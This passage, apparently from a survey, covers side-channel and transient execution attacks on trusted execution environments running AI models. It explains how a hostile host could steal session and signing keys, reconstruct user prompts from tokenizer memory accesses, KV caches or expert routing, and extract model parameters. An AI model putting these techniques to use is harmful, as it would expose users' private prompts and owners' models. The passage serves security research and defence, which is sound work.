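Some TEE services have therefore begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors known to be in a secure building. These services can then reject a key stolen from a machine in the thief's home. A list doesn't stop a transient execution attack by the cloud provider's own staff, because the provider's processors are on it.

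### The key shared by the CPU and the GPU

The key that the CPU's TEE shares with the GPU matters only on machines with confidential GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces this feature to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Cloud customers can already rent such machines, including one from Alibaba Cloud that combines a TDX virtual machine with a GPU.

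The encrypted data pass through what NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* calls bounce buffers. These lie in memory that the host can read, so the host can record everything that goes through them. The host needs the key to decrypt the recording and read the users' prompts and the model's answers, as well as the model's parameters if the CPU's TEE decrypts the model.

Here the host has to record the entire model as it loads, which is a lot of data but not very hard for someone who runs the server. The host can steal the key after recording, as long as the key is still in the TEE. If each of the 25 H100s in the earlier example has its own 32-byte key, the attacker needs 800 bytes of keys, which would take 25 seconds to read at VMScape's rate.

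A session key works for only one session. If the host steals the key after the model has loaded and has no recording of the load, it gets only the prompts and answers that follow. But the host can restart the TEE, record the next load and try to steal the new key. Changing the key therefore forces the attacker to try again, perhaps after a restart that looks suspicious.

The best protection is to let only the GPU hold the model's key, although the session key then still exposes the prompts and answers.

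### Keys for network connections

Users normally reach a model over TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. Each connection has its own encryption keys, which both sides discard when the connection ends. A host that steals one set can decrypt that connection, which might contain a few kilobytes of prompts and answers. The host also needs a recording of the traffic, which it can make because it relays that traffic.

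The leakage rate does offer some protection for these keys. A leak at VMScape's rate reveals at most one key per second, and a popular service may open thousands of connections in that time. The host could therefore spy on a few chosen users but not on everyone, unless it ran many leaks at once.

The server also proves its identity with a long-term private key. A thief with that key and control of the network can impersonate the service to new users until the owner revokes the certificate or it expires. The current version of TLS creates fresh secrets for each connection, so the long-term key can't decrypt recordings of past connections. Some older systems use one RSA key both to prove identity and to protect the data itself, so a thief could also decrypt that data. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP, again without transient execution, that can reconstruct an RSA private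 key by interfering with signatures.

Ragab, Milburn and colleagues, in *CROSSTALK*, showed that an attacker can recover a signing key without reading the key itself. Their target was ECDSA, a signature method that many servers use for TLS. Each ECDSA signature requires a new secret random number. If that number leaks, anyone with the signed message can calculate the private key:

p = (s × k − z) ÷ r (mod n)

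Here p is the private key, k is the random number, and r and s are the two halves of the signature. The value z comes from a hash of the message, and n is a public constant. Everything on the right side of the equation except k is public or easy to work out, so an attacker who leaks the 32 bytes of k can compute the private key.

An SGX enclave gets its random numbers from a generator in the processor. On the affected Intel chips, the numbers pass through a buffer shared by all cores, and the last number stays there until something overwrites it. Ragab and colleagues used a data-sampling attack to read that number from a different core. Many operators had assumed that separating customers by core would stop such attacks.

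The enclave collected its random number in eight four-byte pieces. The attacker used page faults to pause the enclave for a millisecond after each piece, which gave the slower attack on the other core time to read the buffer. The researchers recovered the private key after a single signature in 92 of 100 attempts. They wrote the test enclave, but it used the standard signing function from Intel's SGX development kit, which one of Intel's own attestation enclaves also uses.

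CrossTalk affected many desktop and laptop processors and the smaller Xeons, which some cloud companies then used to offer SGX. It did not work on the larger Xeon Scalable server chip that the researchers tested. Intel issued a microcode fix. Programmers can also remove the weakness by choosing a signature method that needs no random number, or by mixing the private key into k, as OpenSSL does.

Attestation is supposed to guard against impersonation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a weakness in how TLS and attestation are combined. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and all seven let an attacker divert the connection so that a client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. This is possible because attestation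 focuses on what software is running and doesn't establish where the server is. The flaw affects real systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. An attacker who has compromised one machine may therefore be able to read data that users meant to send to another.

### From a leaked key to a decrypted model

No published transient execution attack appears to have used a leaked key to decrypt a commercial model. SGAxe came closest among transient execution attacks, since it forged a report that Intel's server accepted. Among attacks on AI systems, TEE.fail came closest by getting a language model's front end to pass attestation while running outside a TEE, but it relied on physical access.

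Nobody appears to have demonstrated the remaining steps, in which a broker sends a real model's key to a forged TEE and the thief decrypts the stored parameters. Neither step requires a new flaw, since the broker and the cipher would be working as designed. An owner might still stop the theft by limiting which processors can request the key.

Timing may also explain the lack of an example. Most transient execution attacks on SGX came before companies began to run large commercial models in TEEs, and SKYFALL is very recent.

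## What do a model's intermediate values reveal?

An attacker who obtains enough of the intermediate values a model computes from a prompt can often work out the user's words, without the model's parameters or decryption key. Because these values take up kilobytes per token, while the parameters can take up terabytes, even a slow leak can expose the values.

### What the processor computes for each token

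OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example because it produces all the usual kinds of intermediate value. Software on the CPU first tokenizes the prompt, splitting it into tokens and replacing each with its number in a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers that represents the token, and passes it through 24 layers.

Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer stores two shorter lists for each token it has processed, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing that information for every new token. In the second stage, a router picks four of 32 small networks, called experts, to process the token. The layer outputs a new list of 2,880 numbers, which becomes the next layer's input.

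The table below assumes two bytes per number. The times are for a leak of 32 bytes per second, which is VMScape's rate.

| Kind of value | Size for one token | Time to leak | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | 4 bytes | 0.1 seconds | The whole request |
| Embedding | 5.8 KB | 3 minutes | Milliseconds |
| Output of one layer | 5.8 KB | 3 minutes | Milliseconds |
| KV cache, one layer | 2 KB | 1 minute | The whole answer, or longer |
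| KV cache, all 24 layers | 49 KB | 26 minutes | The whole answer, or longer |
| Routing choices, all 24 layers | Up to 45 bytes | 1.4 seconds | Milliseconds |

An attacker who could read any address would take the token IDs, which encode the prompt. The other intermediate values matter because they contain the same information in many more places, and some stay in memory longer or leave the TEE.

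Layer outputs are hard to capture because the software typically reuses their memory soon after each layer finishes. A server that generates ten tokens per second spends about four milliseconds on each layer, and in that time a leak of 1,000 bytes per second captures only two of the output's 2,880 numbers. A hostile host can pause the TEE partway through, but reading one layer's output for a 32-token prompt would take about three minutes at that rate, and the user would notice the delay.

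If the model processes the same input again, it computes the same values, apart from small rounding differences, so the attacker gets another chance to read them. A host usually can't make a user resend a prompt, but many services put the same hidden instructions in front of every prompt, and a busy server may process those instructions thousands of times a day.

The KV cache is easier to catch because the model reads it again for every token it generates. An answer of 500 tokens brings the prompt's stored values through the processor about 500 times. (Half of the layers in gpt-oss-20b look back only 128 tokens, but the others cover the whole text.)

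Some confidential services deliberately move the KV cache out of the TEE and keep it in plaintext in ordinary memory or storage, according to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025). They do this because the cache can grow to gigabytes and encrypting it would slow down the answers. The provider can then read it without attacking anything.

When the model runs on a GPU, an attack on the CPU can reach only the text, the token IDs and any part of the KV cache that the service moves to the CPU's memory.

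### Reading values and inferring them

A transient execution attack reads the bits that make up a value. Other side channels reveal only something that depends on the value, such as how long a step takes or which address the program uses, and the attacker infers the value from that. This can take very little data, because the attacker only has to choose among known possibilities. For example, identifying one token out of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits.

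None of the transient execution attacks described so far, from SgxPectre in 2018 to SKYFALL in 2026, took a language model's intermediate values from a TEE. Downfall may have come closest to being able to, because it leaked old data from the vector registers, which a CPU running a model uses for much of its arithmetic. But Moghimi's timed tests recovered encryption keys.

### How a host recovers prompts inside Intel TDX

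Hornetz and colleagues used TDXRay, a tool that traces which memory a TDX machine uses, to target tokenization. The software finds a token's number by looking the token up in a table in memory, and the address of the matching entry depends on the token. A host that sees the address can therefore infer the token without reading any data.

TDX doesn't let the host edit a confidential virtual machine's page tables, but the TDX module lets the host temporarily block a range of memory for tasks such as moving the machine to another server. Hornetz and colleagues used this function to block the pages that contain the vocabulary. When the tokenizer tries to access one of these pages, the machine stops and the host can identify the page. The host unblocks that page and lets the lookup continue until it reaches another blocked page. The host then tests which of the first page's 64-byte lines are in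 the cache to determine which table entries the tokenizer visited.

The attacking host first has to find the model's vocabulary in memory. In the test with Llama 3.2, the 128,256 tokens were spread over 2,175 memory pages. Finding them took about six hours and several thousand of the host's own prompts, but the host has to do this only once each time the program starts.

After that, a single pass over each prompt was enough. Hornetz and colleagues tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions and used a second language model to clean up the results. They scored each result by the share of characters that matched the original, allowing for insertions and deletions:

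| | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Invented customer profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Invented customer profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 milliseconds for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the attack. A low leakage rate in bytes per second offers little protection here, because the host needs only one address per token.

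The test conditions somewhat favoured the attacker. The victim was a single-core virtual machine running llama.cpp, a program for running open models, and the attacker already knew where the vocabulary was when the accuracy tests began. The attack also requires a known vocabulary, though many private models use the vocabulary of a public one. The two models were small, but this matters less because tokenization normally happens on the CPU even when a much larger model runs on a GPU. Hornetz and colleagues expect that a host could recover a model's answers similarly, but they did not test this. They also built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, which removes this leak.

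### What a power-saving feature gives away

Some side channels reveal a model's decision rather than the user's words. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) exploits AMX, a matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server cores. AMX powers down in stages when idle, so a multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. An attacker whose program shares a core with the model can learn how recently the model used the unit by timing a multiplication in that program. The attacker needs no special privileges and sees none of the model's data, addresses or confidence scores.

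The researchers used this for membership inference, which means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Their model was a 24-layer Transformer, the design behind most language models, and it stopped after layer 12 if it was confident enough. Models tend to be more confident about texts they have trained on, so an early stop suggests that the text was in the training data. The attacker submits the text as a query and then checks how recently the model used AMX. This gave the right answer 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The attack correctly identified 78 percent of the training texts and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others.

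That result is weak evidence about commercial models. The published dimensions imply that the Transformer's layers had only about nine million parameters, and most large language models don't stop early. In a later article about the same attack, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues say the model had a billion parameters, which does not fit those dimensions, and attribute the 81 percent to expert routing instead of early stopping. They also call the 81 percent an upper bound under the test conditions.

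In a separate experiment, the researchers inferred which of two experts a model had used. One had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22, so the two experts kept AMX busy for different lengths of time.

| Difference in layers between the experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

With a difference of two layers, the attack did no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b and most other large mixture-of-experts models, all the experts are the same size, so this signal would probably not show which ones the router had picked.

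The same delays appear when AMX runs inside an SGX enclave, but the accuracy figures come from an ordinary server. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues also used the delays to carry the results of a Spectre attack across a busy network, at one bit every 15 seconds. At that rate, sending a 32-byte key would take about an hour, and sending one layer's output for a single token of gpt-oss-20b would take eight days.

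GPUs have comparable side channels. Some models save time by skipping parts of the KV cache. *SparLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker on a shared GPU can use the pattern of skipped parts to infer each token of an answer, though only from a list of candidates drawn up in advance. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred a user's age from the power consumption of an A100 GPU that several users shared. The A100 predates Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

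### Rebuilding text from the values

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a standard Transformer almost never produce the same internal values. An attacker who obtained these values would therefore have enough information to identify the prompt, but would still need a method for recovering it.

The method recovers the input one token at a time. This works because a layer's output at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker runs a copy of the model and tries candidates for the first token until the copy's output matches the leaked output, then keeps that token and searches for the next. The attacker uses the model's gradients to pick promising candidates, and so tries only a small fraction of the vocabulary.

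The attacker needs the output of only one layer, but for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, that is 184 KB for a 32-token prompt. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token prompts without error, in 28 seconds on average. They had the same success with 50 ten-token prompts on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per parameter.

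*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method that recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. With a longer search and more candidates per token, the figure rose to 97.5 percent. Most mistakes were in common words such as articles and prepositions, so even a flawed result usually contained the names and other content words. An attacker can detect a mistake without knowing the original prompt, because the recomputed values stop matching from that token onwards.

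The same approach works on the KV cache. Luo and colleagues compute the cache entry that each candidate token would produce and keep the one closest to the leaked entry. This works at any layer, so an attacker could use a single layer of the cache, which takes up 65 KB for a 32-token prompt on gpt-oss-20b. Luo and colleagues also proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret transformations and shuffles the rows of each block. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that gets around it. The attacker submits a prompt repeating a single token, which makes the shuffling useless and exposes some of the secret transformation. The attack then recovers the tokens in each block without their order, and a language model arranges them into text close in meaning to the original.

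Routing choices are much smaller than layer outputs, but they reveal almost as much. In each layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router can pick four of 32 experts in 35,960 ways, so for each token the choices contain at most:

24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits

The routing choices for each token take up about 45 bytes. They carry less information than that because the router favours some combinations of experts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) puts the information at no more than 206 bits, or about 26 bytes, per token. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text and the routing choices for that text. The decoder then identified 91.2 percent of the tokens in new 32-token passages from the routing choices alone. A leak of 32 bytes per second could deliver the choices for one such passage in about 45 seconds, but the attacker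 would have to capture them as the model made them.

Reconstructing text by matching requires the model's parameters. Anyone can download these for an open model, but the host of a private model should not have them. Training a decoder requires only examples of text paired with the corresponding leaked values. The host of a private model could produce these by sending in its own prompts, but collecting routing choices for 100 million tokens through a leak of 1,000 bytes per second would take more than seven weeks.

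For images, the evidence is weaker. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad (2026) studied models that split each image into tiles, with the number of tiles depending on the image's shape. Square images took about 2.3 times as long to process as rectangular ones, so an ordinary program on the same computer could infer the shape from the running time. Counts of cache misses also helped distinguish dense images such as X-rays from text documents. The attack did not reconstruct any image, and the tests did not involve a TEE.

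### Partial and noisy leaks

These reconstruction tests mostly gave the attacker complete and accurate values, which a transient execution attack would rarely deliver. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their method still finds the right token if the total error in a token's values is less than half of Δ:

error < Δ ÷ 2

Δ is the smallest distance between the values that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position. A single flipped bit can exceed this limit, because flipping one of a number's leading bits can make it many orders of magnitude too large.

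An attacker could tolerate some errors by counting how many of the numbers match. If 5 percent of bits are flipped, a 16-bit number has a 44 percent chance of being read correctly (0.95 to the power of 16), so about 1,270 of the 2,880 numbers for one token would be correct. The right candidate should then match far more of the numbers than any wrong one, after allowing for rounding. A 256-bit key read once at the same error rate has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being correct. In principle, a leak too noisy to reveal a key without repeated readings could therefore still reveal a prompt.

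The attacker might not need all the numbers either. If each number ruled out three quarters of the remaining candidates, nine would be enough to single out a token from a vocabulary of 201,088, because 4 to the power of 9 is 262,144. The attacker would then need 18 bytes per token instead of 5,760. Missing tokens are a bigger problem. If the leak skips one token, the attacker can try every possible token in its place and see which one lets the next token match, but each additional consecutive missing token multiplies the search by the size of the vocabulary. The attacker could reduce this work by using a language model to guess likely words.

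These estimates assume that the attacker knows which layer, token and position in the list each number came from. Most data-sampling attacks do not reveal this.

Few experiments have tested weak leaks directly. Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the routing choices with random ones and found that accuracy fell but the decoder still recovered some of the text. They did not test the decoder with choices from only some of the layers.

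Fu and colleagues tested something closer to what a slow leak might deliver. They studied models that compress much of a conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state, instead of storing separate values for every token. From only a small part of that state, an observer could predict private facts about the user better than by guessing from how common each answer was. The facts remained predictable after the conversation had moved on to public topics. The predictor chose from a list of possible answers learned from other people's conversations, and it could not rebuild what the user had written. It could still help an attacker who only wanted to know which of several illnesses a user had mentioned.

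## Can small leaks be enough to rebuild the parameters?

The copying times calculated earlier, which run to decades for a trillion-parameter model, assume that every bit of every parameter has to pass through the leak. An attacker may be able to avoid this by choosing what the model processes, using what they already know about its structure, or training their own model to fill in what the leak left out. Researchers have tried all three. None of their attacks used transient execution, and most infer the parameters from some visible effect of the computation instead of reading them, but they show how little information can be enough to rebuild the parameters.

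### What it means to recover a model

In an exact recovery, the attacker recovers the original model's architecture and all its parameters. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, doubt that this is possible in practice, and most researchers aim for a model that behaves like the original. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every input, even if its parameters differ. Real copies fall short of that, so researchers measure their accuracy on the original's task and their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the original, including when both are wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call such a copy a substitute model. An attacker can train one without any side channel by sending the original many queries and fitting the substitute to its answers.

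An attacker's most modest goal is to recover only the model's architecture, which is the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. An architecture can't perform a task until someone trains it, but many attacks on parameters assume that the attacker already knows it.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, recovered the architectures of models in SGX enclaves by single-stepping them and timing each instruction. One timing reveals almost nothing, but each type of layer calls its own functions, and each function produces a recognisable series of timings. The researchers used these series to identify the layers, with an accuracy of 93.6 to 97.3 percent depending on which of three software libraries the model used. The attacker has to know the library and its version but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

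### Choosing the inputs

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered parameters from an SGX enclave without reading any of its data. A neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the products and another parameter called a bias, and passes the sum to an activation function. In their main experiment, this was the exponential function. If the sum is above about 88.72, the result is too large to store, and the SGX version of the function returns early, after 17 instructions. A host that single-steps the enclave can count the instructions to determine whether the sum was above that threshold.

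Suppose a neuron has one input, one secret parameter and no bias. The attacker tries different inputs, halving the range each time, until they find that the neuron crosses the limit at an input of 3.2164. The parameter must then be:

88.72168 ÷ 3.2164 ≈ 27.584

The neurons in the experiment had 11 inputs and a bias, which makes 12 unknowns. The attacker therefore looks for 12 combinations of inputs that bring the sum exactly to one of the function's limits, and solves the 12 equations together. The number of queries for the whole layer is:

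Q = P × N × S

The number of queries depends on the number of unknowns per neuron, the number of neurons, and the number of halvings in each search. For the first layer, which had 100 neurons, 20 halvings per search took 24,000 queries, plus a short calibration. The average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5. With 55 halvings, or 66,000 queries, the largest error fell to 0.15.

The attack made little progress beyond the first layer, because the attacker can control a deeper layer's inputs only through the layers before it. In a second, smaller network, the first layer's outputs always lay between 0 and 1, so the attacker usually cannot push a sum in the next layer as high as 88. Spielman and colleagues found many other limits in the second layer but could not tell positive values from negative ones, so they could not solve for its parameters.

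The leak also depends on the software. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, leaked through sigmoid, a common activation function, but not through softmax, which it computes with vector instructions that avoid branches. This protection can fail in an enclave, which typically relies on the host to report what the processor supports. A dishonest host can report that vector instructions are unavailable, forcing PyTorch to use the leaky version.

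A transient execution attack could in principle read the neuron's sum, and would then need only 12 queries per neuron instead of 240. But the attacker would have to read 12 four-byte sums, which is as much data as the 12 parameters themselves. The original attack has the same limit, since 20 yes-or-no answers per parameter amount to 20 bits. Choosing the inputs lets an attacker recover parameters from a leak that doesn't expose them directly, but it doesn't reduce the amount of information that has to leak.

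Chosen inputs work best on models that make many simple decisions. A decision tree compares one feature of its input, such as a patient's age, with a threshold at each node, and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) recover whole trees by observing these turns. To find which feature a node tests, they change one feature at a time until the turn at that node changes. They then find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Every query also narrows the range for the other nodes on its path.

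The researchers tested this method on ten trees with 17 to 469 nodes. It took between 55 and 20,632 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on all the test data. An older attack that sees only the tree's answers did as well on just one of the ten. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to:

d × l + l × log₂(b ÷ ε)

Here l is the number of leaves, d is the number of features, b is the range of a feature and ε is the precision the attacker wants. Doubling the number of leaves therefore doubles the work, whereas it would quadruple the work of the older attack.

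Sander and colleagues also obtained the turns from real TEEs. On an AMD server, they single-stepped a SEV-SNP virtual machine and read the performance counters, as in CounterSEVeillance. On a current Intel Xeon 6, they read a register that records the last 194 branches the core has taken. By the time the enclave has exited, 103 of those entries record unrelated branches. Each node uses nine entries, so the attack works only on trees at most 11 nodes deep. Six of the ten test trees are deeper. Some software leaks only with certain compiler settings. OpenCV, for example, was vulnerable on SGX only in its debug version.

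A low leakage rate would not have protected these trees from a transient execution attack either. The largest would fit in a few kilobytes, which an attacker could leak in a few minutes at VMScape's rate of 32 bytes per second.

### Filling the gaps by training

SEV encrypts memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore tell whether a program has just overwritten a value with an identical one. Each write reveals one bit about the model's intermediate values, not its parameters. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless produces working parameters from a record of these bits.

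The attacker first trains several dozen small models on data of the same broad type as the victim's, such as photographs, and records the bits that each model produces when it runs. They then train another network, called a hypernetwork, to turn one of these records into parameters for a model that performs the same task. To attack the victim, they give the hypernetwork a record from it. They don't query the victim, and they don't need to know its architecture or have examples of what it classifies. One run is enough if the victim distinguishes two classes. With more classes, the attacker needs at least one run for each, because each run yields a model that separates only one class from the rest.

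The victim models sorted images into two or ten classes with 90 to 98 percent accuracy, and most of the copies reached 77 to 97 percent. A shallow copy reached only 68 to 73 percent on ten classes, but the attacker can generate many different copies from the same records, and a vote among 21 of them raised accuracy to 91 to 94 percent.

Yuan and colleagues simulated the leak for most victims because the single-stepping software for SEV did not yet work with the latest firmware. In the largest type of model, they attacked only the attention layers. Park and colleagues add that a microcode patch can block one of the methods for collecting the bits, and that on SGX even a privileged host cannot use software to read the ciphertext.

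Yuan and colleagues generate new parameters because they expect any attempt to recover the original ones individually to fail. They cite earlier work in which one to five wrong parameters out of about ten million ruined a model. That argument is weak because the earlier researchers had searched for the most damaging parameters to change, and they described changing bits at random as an impractical way to ruin a model. Yuan and colleagues' stronger argument is that the ciphertext reveals nothing about many of the parameters.

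HyperTheft probably needs so little data because its hypernetwork has already learned from the attacker's own models what a photograph classifier looks like. The record mainly has to indicate which class to recognise. A slow transient execution attack that caught a few intermediate values per run might provide similar information, since HyperTheft's results remained good even when the record missed 63 of every 64 writes. But HyperTheft's record also preserves the order of the writes and groups them by address, which most data-sampling attacks cannot do.

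Rakin and colleagues read some of the bits of a model's actual parameters. Their attack uses Rowhammer, a memory fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits above and below it. If the victim's data is placed next to a vulnerable bit in the attacker's memory, the attacker can therefore infer the victim's bit from whether the vulnerable one flips. The attacker needs no special privileges, but must know the model's architecture and have some of the training data, up to a tenth. The experiments did not involve a TEE, where memory encryption would have limited the attacker to reading ciphertext.

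The stolen models used eight bits per parameter. The top bit reveals whether a parameter is positive or negative, which halves its possible range, and each further bit halves the range again. The attacker fixes the parameters for which they have all eight bits and trains the others on the available data. For parameters with only some bits known, training minimises:

prediction error + λ × (total distance of the parameters from the middle of their known ranges)

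The number λ sets how strongly the leaked bits constrain the result. Copies of one family of networks classified more than 90 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test. With only the top bits, the attacker could build a substitute model and design misleading images with it. These fooled the victim model about as well as images designed with full access to the victim's parameters.

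Reading only the top bit of each parameter could shorten some transient execution attacks. TSA-L1, one of AMD's 2025 leaks, let the attacker choose which bit to read. At Branch Privilege Injection's 5,600 bytes per second, reading the top bits of 8 billion one-byte parameters would take two days, compared with 17 for the full parameters. For a trillion parameters at 1,000 bytes per second, it would take four years instead of 32. The attacker would have to recover the other seven bits of each parameter through training.

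### When the TEE holds only a small secret

Some designs that split a model's work between a CPU's TEE and an unprotected GPU leave the parameters on the GPU in a shuffled order, and keep that order secret inside the TEE. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, break one such design, modelled on the published system TransLinkGuard. They assume that the TEE leaks nothing. Their attacker controls the host and the GPU, and can choose the values that go into the TEE.

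In each layer, the TEE adds random noise to a list of intermediate values, shuffles the list and sends it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies it by the shuffled parameters, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise from the result. To calculate that effect, the TEE would have to do the same large multiplication itself. For LLaMA-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this took 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. The design instead prepares ten lists of noise and their effects in advance and mixes them in new random proportions each time, which takes 0.23 milliseconds.

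The noise is then much less random than it looks. Each list contains 14,336 numbers, but every possible mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker first sends in a list of zeros slightly more than ten times, and gets back pure noise. From these samples they calculate a filter:

C = I − QQᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the noise. Applying C to any mixture of the ten noise lists gives zero. The attacker then sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, filters out the noise, and sees where the shuffle moved the 1. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole shuffle.

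Recovering one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times as fast as the protected version. Saini and colleagues tested the attack on a simulation of the design. Preparing more noise lists only slows the attack. Generating fresh noise every time would prevent it, but would increase the wait for the first word of an answer from 3.6 to 187 seconds.

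Exact recovery is possible here with very little stolen information because the attacker already has all the parameters in shuffled form. A transient execution attack could also exploit such a design by reading the shuffles. The two shuffles for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B cover 14,336 and 4,096 positions, so at two bytes per position they take up about 37 kilobytes. At 32 bytes per second, an attacker could read them in 19 minutes and the shuffles for the whole model in about ten hours. Reading the parameters themselves at that rate would take 16 years. Fresh noise would not help against such an attack.

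### Would any of this work on a large model?

| Attack | Target | What the attacker has | Runs or queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | First layer with 1,200 parameters, in SGX | Control of the host, chosen inputs, architecture | 24,000 to 66,000 queries | All 1,200 parameters, approximately |
| Sander and colleagues | Decision trees of 17 to 469 nodes | Control of the host, chosen inputs, range of each feature | 55 to 20,632 queries | Full agreement with the original |
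| Yuan and colleagues | Image classifiers with 2 or 10 classes | View of the ciphertext, data of a similar type | At least 1 to 10 observed runs, no queries | Mostly 77–97% accuracy |
| Rakin and colleagues | Image classifiers, the largest with 132 million parameters, no TEE | An ordinary program, architecture, up to 10% of the training data | Repeated memory faults, no queries | Over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one family |
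| Saini and colleagues | LLaMA-3 8B, partly shielded | Control of the host and GPU, chosen inputs, shuffled parameters | 14,346 queries per layer | Exact copy |

Only the last attack targeted a large language model, and it relied on a flaw in the design. The others may not scale. If Spielman and colleagues' method worked on every layer of LLaMA-3 8B, it would take 160 billion queries at 20 per parameter, or about 500 years at ten queries per second. Single-stepping would make each query even slower. Reading the parameters through VMScape's slow leak would take far less time.

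The method also relies on inputs that can be arbitrarily large numbers, but a language model's user can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models also rescale the values that enter each layer, which Spielman and colleagues expect to block their fast search. On a GPU, the attacker would have to find an entirely different leak.

Training is also harder when the target is a language model. HyperTheft's copies choose among at most ten answers, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and its abilities can't be described by a short list of classes. DeepSteal's attacker needs part of the victim's training data, which language model developers usually keep secret. The attacker would also need enough computing power to train a very large model.

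Rakin came to a similar conclusion in an April 2026 personal essay for Computer Architecture Today, the ACM SIGARCH blog. Rakin thinks that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably recover model parameter information" from large language models, and that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for smaller image models. Rakin recommends that researchers look for coarse facts, such as which parameters are positive or how many are zero, and use them to help train a model that behaves like the original on the inputs that matter to the attacker.

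There are also reasons to expect that small leaks could be enough for a large model. The first is that attackers often already know much of the model. If a company has adapted a public model, a small LoRA slice may be the only secret part. In Saini and colleagues' attack, which relied on this kind of prior knowledge, each layer of Llama 3.1 405B took less than four times as many queries as a layer of LLaMA-3 8B, although the whole model has about 50 times as many parameters. This is because the number of queries depends on a layer's width, not its parameter count.

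Models also tolerate imprecise parameters. Brown and colleagues' small language model still worked well with little more than one bit per parameter, but they chose those bits by analysing the complete model. Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model would work nearly as well with the top bits from a leak.

Finally, an attacker can collect information from the model's ordinary answers, which arrive at network speed and don't depend on the leak. Zhao and colleagues cite research that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources. Yuan and colleagues found that starting from HyperTheft's parameters greatly reduced the number of queries needed to train a substitute. An attacker who only needs similar behaviour could therefore get most of the necessary information from the answers and use the slow leak only for the rest.

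## How do processor and system fixes stop the leak?

A transient execution attack works in stages, and a fix has to break only one of them. It can clear the secret from the buffers before the attacker can read it, stop the processor from running the transient instructions, or keep the attacker off the victim's core. When the victim is a TEE, it also matters who applies the fix, because the host is the suspected attacker and can skip any step it is supposed to perform.

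### Where each fix breaks the leak

After the data-sampling attacks of 2019, Intel changed VERW, a little-used old instruction, so that it also overwrites the core's buffers. The operating system runs it before handing a core to an untrusted program. Intel had already responded to Foreshadow by adding a command that empties the first-level cache. Oleksenko and colleagues added these steps to their test programs and repeated their automated search for leaks. Either step stopped data sampling, and emptying the cache with the new command stopped Foreshadow. WBINVD, an older instruction that also empties caches, stopped neither attack. Intel said in 2019 that its fixes slowed consumer computers by at most 3 percent and data-centre workloads by up to 9 percent.

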